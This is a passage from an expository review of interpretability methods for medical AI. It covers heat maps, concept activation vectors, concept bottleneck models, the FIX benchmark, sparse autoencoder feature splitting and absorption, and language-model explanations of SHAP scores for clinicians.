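| Study | Standard deviation of systolic pressure (mmHg) | Average error (mmHg) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 18.3 | 11.35 | 0.36 |
| Gerrits and colleagues | 15.6 | 8.96 | 0.40 |
| Pushpanathan and colleagues | about 20 | 14.12 | 0.19 |
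| Roa and colleagues (best network) | 16.2 | 10.78 | 0.22 |

The error and the R² are both lower in the German study than in Poplin's because the Germans' blood pressures varied less and were easier to guess. All seven German networks had errors between 10.8 and 11.4 mmHg, which suggests that the data, rather than the network design, limits accuracy. Part of the problem may be inaccuracy in the cuff readings that the networks learn from. *Non-Contact Optical Blood Pressure Biometry Using AI-Based Analysis of Non-Mydriatic Fundus Imaging* cites a study in which trained observers' average readings differed by as much as 5 to 10 mmHg.

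A network could also estimate blood pressure without detecting any effect of blood pressure, because pressure rises with age and these networks can estimate age to within about three years. Gerrits and colleagues found clear evidence of such a shortcut for testosterone. Their network had an R² of 0.54 for testosterone in the whole sample, but only 0.03 when they trained and tested it on women alone and 0.04 on men alone, so it had mostly been distinguishing men from women. The evidence was less clear for blood pressure, which the network predicted better than a regression on age and sex did, so it must have used something else as well. Within age groups, R² for systolic pressure fell from 0.40 to between 0.23 and 0.30 for people under 50, and to 0.04 for older people. Some of this fall is expected, because people of similar age have more similar pressures.

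Pushpanathan and colleagues predicted the diagnosis of hypertension more successfully than the blood pressure reading. They counted people as hypertensive if their pressure was at least 140/90, they took medication for it or they reported a history of it. The AUROC was 0.78 on their own data and 0.83 and 0.73 on two outside datasets. The network could distinguish patients whose treatment had brought their pressure below 140/90 from people without hypertension (0.74), but it distinguished them less well from patients whose pressure was still high despite treatment (0.65).

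This pattern fits a suggestion in *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* that the retina may reflect years of pressure on the vessels more than current pressure. If so, a photograph of the patient whose tablets have lowered her pressure to 118/76 contains some history that a single reading lacks, such as her earlier high pressure. But treated patients also tend to be older than people without hypertension, and the network may be responding to their age.

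### Why a highlighted vessel is not a reason

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps to see what their networks relied on. These maps colour the parts of a picture that most influenced a prediction. They showed three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each type of prediction, without saying what the network had been predicting, and asked what the maps highlighted. The optic disc in the table is where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

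| Prediction | Vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |

The researchers found it encouraging that the maps for systolic pressure highlighted blood vessels. But the maps for age and smoking highlighted vessels nearly as often, so a doctor who saw a map with vessels highlighted could not tell whether the network was predicting blood pressure, age or smoking. A vessel's width, colour, twists and branches all occupy the same pixels. If the network responds to narrow arteries, the doctor has to supply the concept "narrow" herself, and could just as easily supply "twisted". *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction between which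 part of an image a network uses and what it detects there.

The estimates of diastolic pressure, with an R² of 0.32, were almost as good as those of systolic pressure, but nearly all the diastolic maps were unspecific. Poplin and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread across the whole retina, in which case a map of locations would show little. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately for the purpose, which may have relied on different information from the networks that produced the published results.

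Some heat maps barely depend on the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which a network with random weights produced maps similar to those of a trained one. According to *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, two common methods passed this kind of test and others did not. One that passed was Grad-CAM, which Pushpanathan and colleagues used. Their maps also highlighted the large vessels and, for hypertension, the area around the optic disc. A map from a method that passes reflects what the network has learned, but the doctor still has to guess which property of the vessel matters.

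Researchers can test a guess by changing the picture. *Foundation model-based haemoglobin concentration estimation and anaemia risk assessment* describes a network that estimates haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, from retinal photographs. The researchers made heat maps, but they also altered the brightness and colour saturation of the arteries alone and recorded how the estimates changed. A doctor can understand and dispute a statement such as "The estimate falls when the arteries are paler", but a coloured patch over an artery makes no claim to dispute.

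### Concept vectors

Editing photographs works for brightness, but it would be laborious for most of the signs that doctors name. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts from examples of a concept and looks for it inside the network. One of their tests used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). To find out whether microaneurysms matter for grade 1, a researcher would proceed as follows:

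1. Collect photographs that show microaneurysms and others that do not. They need not come from the training data, and in some experiments Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, so that each photograph becomes a list of numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of lists. The *concept vector*, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the photographs with microaneurysms.
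4. Take photographs of grade 1 eyes and calculate how the network's score for grade 1 would change if the activations moved a very small step along v.
5. Count the share of these photographs for which the score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.

In symbols, if f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x and h turns activations into the score for grade 1, step 4 calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

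where the gradient ∇h gives the effect of a small change in each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations and v is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2), then S is 0.40 − 0.12 = +0.28, and more of the concept would raise the score. If the gradient for another is (0.1, −0.5), S is 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, and more of the concept would lower it. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

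Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even sets chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random counterexamples each time, and reject the concept unless the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each change. A concept that raises every photograph's score by a negligible amount gets a TCAV score of 1, so a high TCAV score shows a consistent effect but not necessarily a large one.

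*FUTURE-AI* reports that microaneurysms scored high for grade 1, as they should, and that the method found the correct signs for some of the grades. Kim and colleagues treat differences between the network and the expert's knowledge as clues to the network's errors. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists other concepts in the test, including bleeding, new vessels and the scars left by laser treatment. A network that relies on laser scars is partly recognising patients a doctor has already treated, much as the intensive-care models learned the effects of treatment. A heat map could highlight the scars without identifying them, whereas a TCAV score is tied to a named concept such as "laser scars".

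Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the test with a different network and six signs. They used 45 photographs with each sign and 20 sets of 45 without it. Microaneurysms were again the most important sign for grade 1. For grade 2, abnormal small vessels within the retina scored highest, although doctors associate them mainly with grade 3. Either the network had learned something the guidelines do not contain, or the vector represented something other than its label.

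The second possibility is hard to exclude, because a concept vector captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were all pinstripes. Photographs of new vessels come from eyes with severe disease, which usually have other damage too, so a vector for new vessels could easily become a vector for severe disease. To prevent this, Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other signs between the two sets. Only 49 of their photographs showed new vessels, the rarest sign, so they had few examples to choose from.

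TCAV is also limited to concepts for which someone has collected examples. A network may rely on a pattern that doctors have no word for, just as language models use some features that people have no word for, and no set of labelled examples would reveal it.

### Vessel width and hospital records

To build a concept vector for "narrowed arteries", somebody has to sort photographs into narrowed and normal, which brings back the problem of thresholds. Graziani and colleagues avoided this with *regression concept vectors*, which represent a measurement. In step 3, they replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations, and v is the direction in which the measurement increases fastest.

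For example, software can measure the width of the retinal arteries, which averaged 154 thousandths of a millimetre in the German study. A researcher could fit a regression from a network's activations to these widths and then calculate how the estimate of systolic pressure changes along v. If the estimate falls as width increases, the network associates narrower arteries with higher pressure. This method doesn't require a cutoff for calling an artery "narrowed".

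Graziani and colleagues summarise the result as a *bidirectional relevance* score. They divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across the pictures, then multiply by the regression's R². If the average change is −0.4, the standard deviation is 0.2 and R² is 0.6, the relevance is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. The sign shows whether a larger measurement raises or lowers the prediction. If the activations contain little information about the measurement, R² is low, which brings the score closer to zero.

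*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that when regression vectors were applied to microscope images of tissue that might contain breast cancer, contrast and correlation were the most relevant measurements. Both describe texture. Correlation is roughly how well one pixel predicts its neighbour. Software can measure it exactly, but pathologists do not usually describe cells in terms of it. A regression vector therefore removes the need for a threshold but does not ensure that the measurement is a domain concept.

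Mincu and colleagues (2021) extended TCAV to hospital records, where the input is a series of measurements and treatments instead of a picture. The main complication is time, because a patient may have failing kidneys on Tuesday but not on Monday. The examples therefore have to specify when the concept applies, and its influence on a prediction can change from hour to hour. They tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, and on public intensive care records. A TCAV score for "failing kidneys" would be closer to how a doctor describes the patient than separate SHAP scores for creatinine, urea and urine output. But somebody still has to choose which patients count as examples, and a rule such as "creatinine above 3.5" would reintroduce the threshold.

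### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV examines a network that has already been trained, and that network may not use the concepts that doctors use. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, must use them because it works in two stages. The first stage predicts named concepts from the photograph, and the second predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. A doctor can check each predicted concept against the photograph and correct any that are wrong.

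Storås and Sundgaard built such models for diabetic retinopathy. A neural network gives each photograph a score for each sign, and a logistic regression turns the scores into a grade. Training requires photographs labelled with both the grade and the signs, and only one collection, FGADR, had labels for all six signs. It contains 1,842 photographs, compared with more than 42,000 in the four collections that have grades. A version with only the four most common signs could use three more collections. The balanced accuracy in the table is an average over the five grades.

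| Model | Test photographs | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | All four collections | 81.2% | 62.3% |
| Four concepts | All four collections | 71.9% | 44.8% |
| Six concepts | All four collections | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| No concepts | FGADR only | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Four concepts | FGADR only | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Six concepts | FGADR only | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Six concepts, errors corrected in every photograph | FGADR only | 54.0% | 59.0% |
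| Six concepts, errors corrected only in misgraded photographs | FGADR only | 64.6% | 69.4% |

About 68% of the photographs in the four collections show no retinopathy, so a model that always answered "none" would be almost as accurate as the four-concept model, which scored 71.9%. The six-concept model failed outside FGADR, probably because its training set was too small and too uniform. Within FGADR, it matched the ordinary network on balanced accuracy but not on accuracy.

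The last two rows report tests of the main advantage claimed for these models, that a doctor can correct them. The corrections replaced every wrong concept score in a photograph with a typical score for a sign that is clearly present or clearly absent. Correcting the scores only in photographs that the model had misgraded raised balanced accuracy by 13 points, but nobody in a clinic knows in advance which grades are wrong. Correcting the scores in every photograph raised balanced accuracy by only 3 points and slightly lowered overall accuracy, so the corrections must have introduced some new grading errors.

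### What a concept score can leak

One explanation is that yes-or-no signs are too coarse. The grade depends on the amount of damage as well as its type. On the international scale, more than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina is enough for grade 3. A concept that records only whether haemorrhages are present cannot distinguish an eye with three from an eye with a hundred.

Another problem raised by critics of bottleneck models is *leakage*, in which a concept score carries information not described by its name. The second stage receives a number, such as 0.81 or 0.97, rather than a plain "yes". If photographs with more haemorrhages tend to get higher scores, the second stage can learn to infer the amount of bleeding from a score labelled "haemorrhage present". The score could also vary with the patient's age or the type of camera, and the second stage would use that too if it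 helped to predict the grade. The doctor would then see a grade that appeared to follow from six familiar signs but also depended on other information.

Leakage could also explain how an accurate correction leads to a wrong grade. Suppose an eye has one faint haemorrhage. The first stage misses it, giving it a score of 0.2, but the model still correctly assigns grade 2. The doctor marks the haemorrhage as present, and the software changes the score to 0.99. In the training data, scores that high belonged mostly to eyes with heavy bleeding, so the second stage raises the grade to 3. Storås and Sundgaard did not test for this, but they made their corrections in the same way.

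The simplest reply from defenders of bottleneck models is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage, so that the model can't use fine differences between scores. This usually lowers accuracy, and six yes-or-no signs allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Another reply is to train the two stages separately, so that training doesn't reward the first stage for encoding extra information about the grade in its scores. Storås and Sundgaard did this, but their first stage started from the weights of a network already trained to grade retinopathy, so information about the grade could still have reached the scores.

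A third reply is to let the extra information through openly. Developers can add a concept for the number of haemorrhages, or give the second stage an input labelled "other" so that the doctor can see how much of the grade comes from information the named concepts don't cover. Some leakage may also be harmless. If a haemorrhage score reflects the amount of bleeding, it adds detail about the concept it names, and an ophthalmologist would probably want the model to use that detail. She would object if the score reflected the camera. The two cases look the same on her screen, so developers have to distinguish them by experiment, for example by checking whether the score changes between cameras when the signs are the same.

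### Scoring features against expert knowledge

Concept vectors and bottleneck models both need experts to label examples, which is expensive. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, ask whether software can find groups of pixels, words or readings that match an expert's concepts without such labels. FIX stands for Features Interpretable to eXperts. It covers three fields with two datasets each:

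- In cosmology, the data are maps of matter in the universe, where the expert features are clusters and voids, and the changing brightness of objects such as exploding stars.
- In psychology, they are messages between Wikipedia editors, rated for politeness in four languages, and Reddit comments labelled by emotion.
- In medicine, they are chest X-rays and video images from gallbladder operations, where the expert features are organs and other anatomical structures.

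A method divides each input into groups, and every group gets an alignment score from 0 to 1. For the medical images, this is the group's overlap with the best-matching structure, or the number of pixels they share divided by the number in either. In the other fields, experts helped to write a formula, such as one that rewards a group for being all void or all cluster. The FIXScore of an input with d pixels, words or readings is

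FIXScore = (1/d) × Σᵢ (average alignment of the groups that contain item i).

Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods align poorly with expert knowledge. The table compares the best method for each dataset with two trivial ones. Scores can't be compared across rows because each field measures alignment differently.

| Dataset | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
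|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maps of matter | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Changing brightness | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For surgery and emotion, no method did better than leaving the input undivided. CRAFT, the one method in the comparison designed to find concepts, scored 0.03 on the surgical images, worse than random groups. Single words scored 0.58 for emotion, the lowest of any method, although the paper's text describes them as the best features for both language datasets.

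Undivided surgical images score high partly because of how the benchmark measures overlap. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, with the liver covering 50 and the gallbladder 10. As a single group, the image overlaps with the liver by 50/100, so its FIXScore is 0.5. Suppose a method instead divides the image into ten groups of 10 pixels, none of which crosses an organ's edge. One group is exactly the gallbladder and scores 1. Five groups lie inside the liver and score 10/50 = 0.2 each, and the four in the background score 0. The FIXScore is (10 × 1 + 50 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.2. A surgeon would find the divided image more useful because it isolates the gallbladder, but it gets less than half the score of the undivided one.

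The comparison also doesn't include SHAP or ordinary heat maps. Most of the methods divide an input into groups without scoring how much each group influenced a prediction, so the results show that good groups are hard to find automatically but are weaker evidence about whether existing explanations mislead experts. For the chest X-rays, another neural network, rather than radiologists, outlined the 14 structures. These are parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the heart, so a method that found them perfectly would still not identify the signs of disease within them.

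Jin and colleagues chose features that experts in each field generally accept and left conflicting expert opinions to later work. That is a reasonable starting point for organs, but anyone building a similar benchmark for blood pressure would have to choose between the American and European guidelines before scoring anything.

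## Language-model features finer or coarser than human words

A concept vector tests for a concept that doctors have already named. To find out what else a network has learned, researchers can extract features from its activations, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*, and then look for names for them. Most research on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, which predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in a text. The features that sparse autoencoders find are often narrower or broader than any human word, and how narrow they are depends partly on a number the researcher picks before training.

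### From activations to a dictionary

Single neurons in a language model often have no clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so each feature is a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

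An ordinary autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A sparse autoencoder, as *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains, expands the input into a longer list of features but keeps most of them near zero. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

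Here b is a constant, each d is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, and each f is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that feature on this token. The number of features, m, is the *dictionary size*. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that calculates the strengths, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. Some later versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

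Neither term refers to human concepts. The researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for it, or asks a language model to write one.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They recorded its activations on 8 billion tokens and trained autoencoders with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072.

In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature covered base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three. One responded more to letters in base64 and another more to digits. By decoding the strings, the researchers found that the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 features there were many more. The researchers call this *feature splitting*. It also happened to a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which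 makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary had narrower versions of this feature, including one for machine learning ("the dataset") and one for abstract algebra ("the subgroup").

Dictionary size therefore determines how fine the features are. A small dictionary for medical text might have one feature for hypertension, while a larger one might have separate features for hypertension in pregnancy and in kidney disease. Unlike the concepts in the small medical hierarchy described earlier, the features do not form a tree, because they can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

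Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller one summarizes them. If so, using a smaller dictionary would be like moving up an ontology, where the description loses detail but stays true. Later experiments make this hard to believe.

### General features with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether general features are active everywhere they should be. They used spelling because it is clear which words begin with S. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of such tokens it detects, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

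The researchers then checked which feature the model was using. Deleting the "short" feature from the activations damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other feature did. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. For this word, the specific feature carried the first-letter information in place of the general one, which Chanin and colleagues call *absorption*.

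The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors a and s represent "starts with S" and "short", and the activations for the word "short" are a + s. A dictionary with one feature for each direction reconstructs these activations exactly, with two features at strength 1 and a penalty of 2λ. Replacing the second feature with the combined feature (a + s)/√2 keeps the reconstruction exact but requires only one active feature, at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. For this to work, the general "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short".

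This saving is possible whenever one feature never occurs without another. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the second occurred only with the first, the autoencoder learned a version of the first that switched off when the second was present. Medical vocabularies consist largely of such pairs. For example, every patient with stage 2 hypertension has hypertension.

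To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens where an ordinary classifier correctly identified the first letter from the activations but none of the general first-letter features activated. They counted those of these tokens where one specific feature clearly represented the letter, and divided that count by the number of tokens the classifier got right. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, across three language models. Larger dictionaries and stronger sparsity made it worse. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several specific features represent the letter together or where the general feature still activates, but more weakly.

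A gap of this kind would be easy to miss in a hospital. A feature labelled "hypertension" might not activate for pregnant patients with hypertension because a narrower feature activates for them instead. The label would be correct for every record that activated the feature, but a doctor who used it to search for hypertensive patients would not find the pregnant ones. Vague terms make such gaps harder to detect. If a feature for "high blood pressure" does not activate for a patient at 138/86, it may have a gap, or it may correspond to something close to the European definition.

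### No single correct dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary of features could be the correct one. The features in such a dictionary would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary, or learned set of features, is complete by moving features into it from a larger one. If this improves the reconstruction of the model's activations, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there. The paper applies this test to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and to two for Gemma. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had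 no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one active on the phrase "make sure". A small dictionary therefore leaves out some of the information in a large one, so it is not only a coarser summary.

To see whether features have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong candidates were random, so even a vague description would often have been enough. The second autoencoder also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the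 directions, so the listed parts may not fully describe many features.

The sparsity penalty can also combine concepts that people keep separate. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. Nine combined features, such as "blue square", can represent the same objects with only one active, so the penalty favours them if the dictionary is large enough. Similarly, a radiologist thinks separately about what a finding is and which side it is on, but the dictionary might have one feature for fluid around the left lung and another for fluid around the right.

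The features aren't arbitrary, though. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size on two models that differed only in their random starting points. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Dictionaries of a given size evidently capture recurring patterns, but someone still has to choose the size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether another method could find a correct set of features.

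### Several levels at once

In *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, one dictionary contains several smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Apart from a small technical term, the training minimises the sum of the errors at all five sizes:

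‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖².

This removes the reward for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If the general feature is active on the word "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1, because only s is missing. If the general feature is inactive, the error is 2. Later features can't reduce this error because the first reconstruction doesn't use them.

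The table compares these autoencoders with a standard type that has the same average number of active features, 40 per token.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small language model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including names. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 features, this feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature for female words still responded to the name. Training the Matryoshka dictionary took about 50% longer than training a standard one.

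Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automated measures and leave tests with people to future work. The levels also needn't match an expert's. Training selects features for the smallest dictionary by how much they reduce the reconstruction error, which favours patterns that are common in the data. Doctors consider autoimmune disease a broad category, but in data from a hospital that treats few such patients, its feature might appear only at a late level, after several narrow features for chest pain.

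### Records and scans

Researchers have begun to train sparse autoencoders on medical models, and the features they find vary widely in how broad they are. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studies a model trained on outpatient and intensive-care records. At the model's first layer, 45.7% of the features respond to a single type of token, so they just duplicate entries in the record. By the sixth layer only 0.5% do, and a typical feature covers about 30 types from several clinical categories. A doctor would recognize the early features but learn little from them. The later ones could be useful syndromes or mixtures with no medical meaning, and it takes medical knowledge to tell which.

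The paper also measures how much predictive performance drops when these features replace the original activations. When the researchers restricted the data so that it could not reveal the outcome, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.914 to 0.836 on the Boston intensive-care records and from 0.800 to 0.697 on the outpatient records. On a third dataset it barely changed (0.880 and 0.871). The two larger drops exceed those from using guideline categories in the stroke study, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

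Results for medical images look better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recover 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks, and that the features correspond to single concepts that follow anatomy. A language model judged whether the features matched the concepts. If such a judge sees only images on which a feature is active, it can confirm that the label fits those images but miss others on which the feature should have been active. Anatomy is also an easier target than disease, as it was in the FIX benchmark.

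*Glyph* (2026) reports that standard autoencoders produce mostly fine features and neglect broader concepts in the clinical hierarchy, so it uses nested dictionaries on scans, written reports and laboratory results. It then joins the three lists of features into one. The combined list would presumably still have separate entries for fluid around the lung in the scan and in the report, and somebody would have to notice that they are the same finding.

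Other researchers define concepts by what the model has learned and consult medical terms later. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), each feature has its own span of time, and clinical labels serve only to check the features afterwards. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) extracts features from clinical notes and uses them to control the model's further training. In both papers, a feature can be useful to the researchers even if doctors have no word for it.

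### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that people should invent words for such features. The premise of their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that they seem to share will differ on inspection. Their main example of a concept that only a machine had comes from chess. Other researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

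The argument for new words has three parts. First, a short name lets people refer to a concept without describing it at length, and combine it with other words, as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse". Second, words that survive in a language tend to have a useful level of detail, since people stop using those that are too specific or too vague. Third, an unfamiliar label helps prevent wishful thinking. A researcher who calls a neuron that tracks sentiment "sentiment" will assume that it matches the human concept. If the hypertension feature that ignores pregnant patients had a new label, the doctor would know to expect gaps, but not where they are.

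Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by adding a word to Gemma's vocabulary. Gemma represents every word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the new word's list, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

- For length, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of a given length. The original model never met the limits, while many answers to the new word did.
- For variety, they asked for a whole number from 1 to 9. The original model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having named a randomly chosen number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
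- For quality, they trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite.

Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. Only the third word conveys a concept from the model to people. From it, the researchers learned that Gemma gives high ratings to effusive answers with rich language and low ratings to refusals, which is easy to express in English.

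### Can existing words do the job?

The position paper responds to the objection that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. A follow-up experiment gives this objection some support. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained new words for seven concepts and then asked the model to describe each one in English. It replaced the new word in the prompt with this description and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%). The table shows five of the seven concepts.

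| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The difference in the averages comes from one concept, "like". Without it, the new words average 90% and the descriptions 92%. But people already had names for all seven concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that have none. A harder test used a concept that no ordinary word describes, namely answers to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. The researchers could teach the model this concept with a new word, whereas giving it examples in the prompt generally failed.

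They also found that a model can give an existing word its own meaning. When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". When they requested "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another model, Gemini, fell from 37 to 4. English speakers would not expect "lack" to mean "brief". An explanation entirely in familiar words can therefore mislead people if the model uses those words differently than they do.

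Kovalerchuk's objection to foreign terms applies equally to a word that only a model uses, at least when a doctor is deciding about a patient. None of these experiments tested whether experts in a field could learn such a word and reason with it. Medicine regularly adds new terms, however, so a permanent ban on them would be too strict. Doctors could use "pre-hypertension" at once because it came with a range in mmHg that anyone with a blood pressure cuff could check. The new words in Gemma have no such definition. Before a doctor could use one in a medical explanation, someone would need a way to tell, without running the model, which patients it applies to.

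## Turning model scores into sentences for clinicians

Doctors would not need to learn a model's features if software could reliably translate the model's output into clinical terms. Several research groups now give a model's SHAP scores to a language model and have it write a paragraph in those terms. The paragraph may be less precise than the model's input, for example by saying "elevated" where the model used a number.

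### Predicting deaths from heart failure

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains its predictions. The data cover 13,659 stays in the newest version of the Boston intensive-care database, 2,103 of which ended in death.

The models started with 18 features from the first 24 hours, such as age, the lowest blood urea nitrogen (BUN) and whether the patient received each of four drugs. The researchers then added information from SNOMED CT, a large ontology of clinical terms, in two ways. They turned each concept's position in the hierarchy into a list of 32 numbers, called an *embedding*, and combined the lists for all of a patient's recorded concepts. They also counted the patient's concepts in each of several broad categories. The table gives the AUROC for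 four types of model.

| Model | 18 features | With embeddings | With embeddings and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

All four models improved significantly, but the best one identified only 18% of the deaths, compared with 20% before the additions. Some of the improvement may also not carry over to practice. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge, so if the SNOMED concepts came from those codes, the models used information that no doctor has on the first day.

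### From SHAP scores to a paragraph

The explanation for a patient takes five steps:

1. The software ranks the features by the size of their SHAP scores and labels each one as raising or lowering the risk.
2. It merges the 32 embedding numbers into a single entry, because none of them corresponds to a clinical term.
3. Ordinary program code compares each measurement with a table of thresholds from published studies and attaches a status, such as "elevated".
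4. The software retrieves the SNOMED concepts for the stay and passages from the patient's notes.
5. A language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, receives all of this, plus some general clinical facts about each feature, and writes the explanation.

The published example ends with a summary that contains no numbers. It mentions "elevated BUN levels", reduced urine output and low oxygen, and suggests that the heart failure is affecting the kidneys and lungs.

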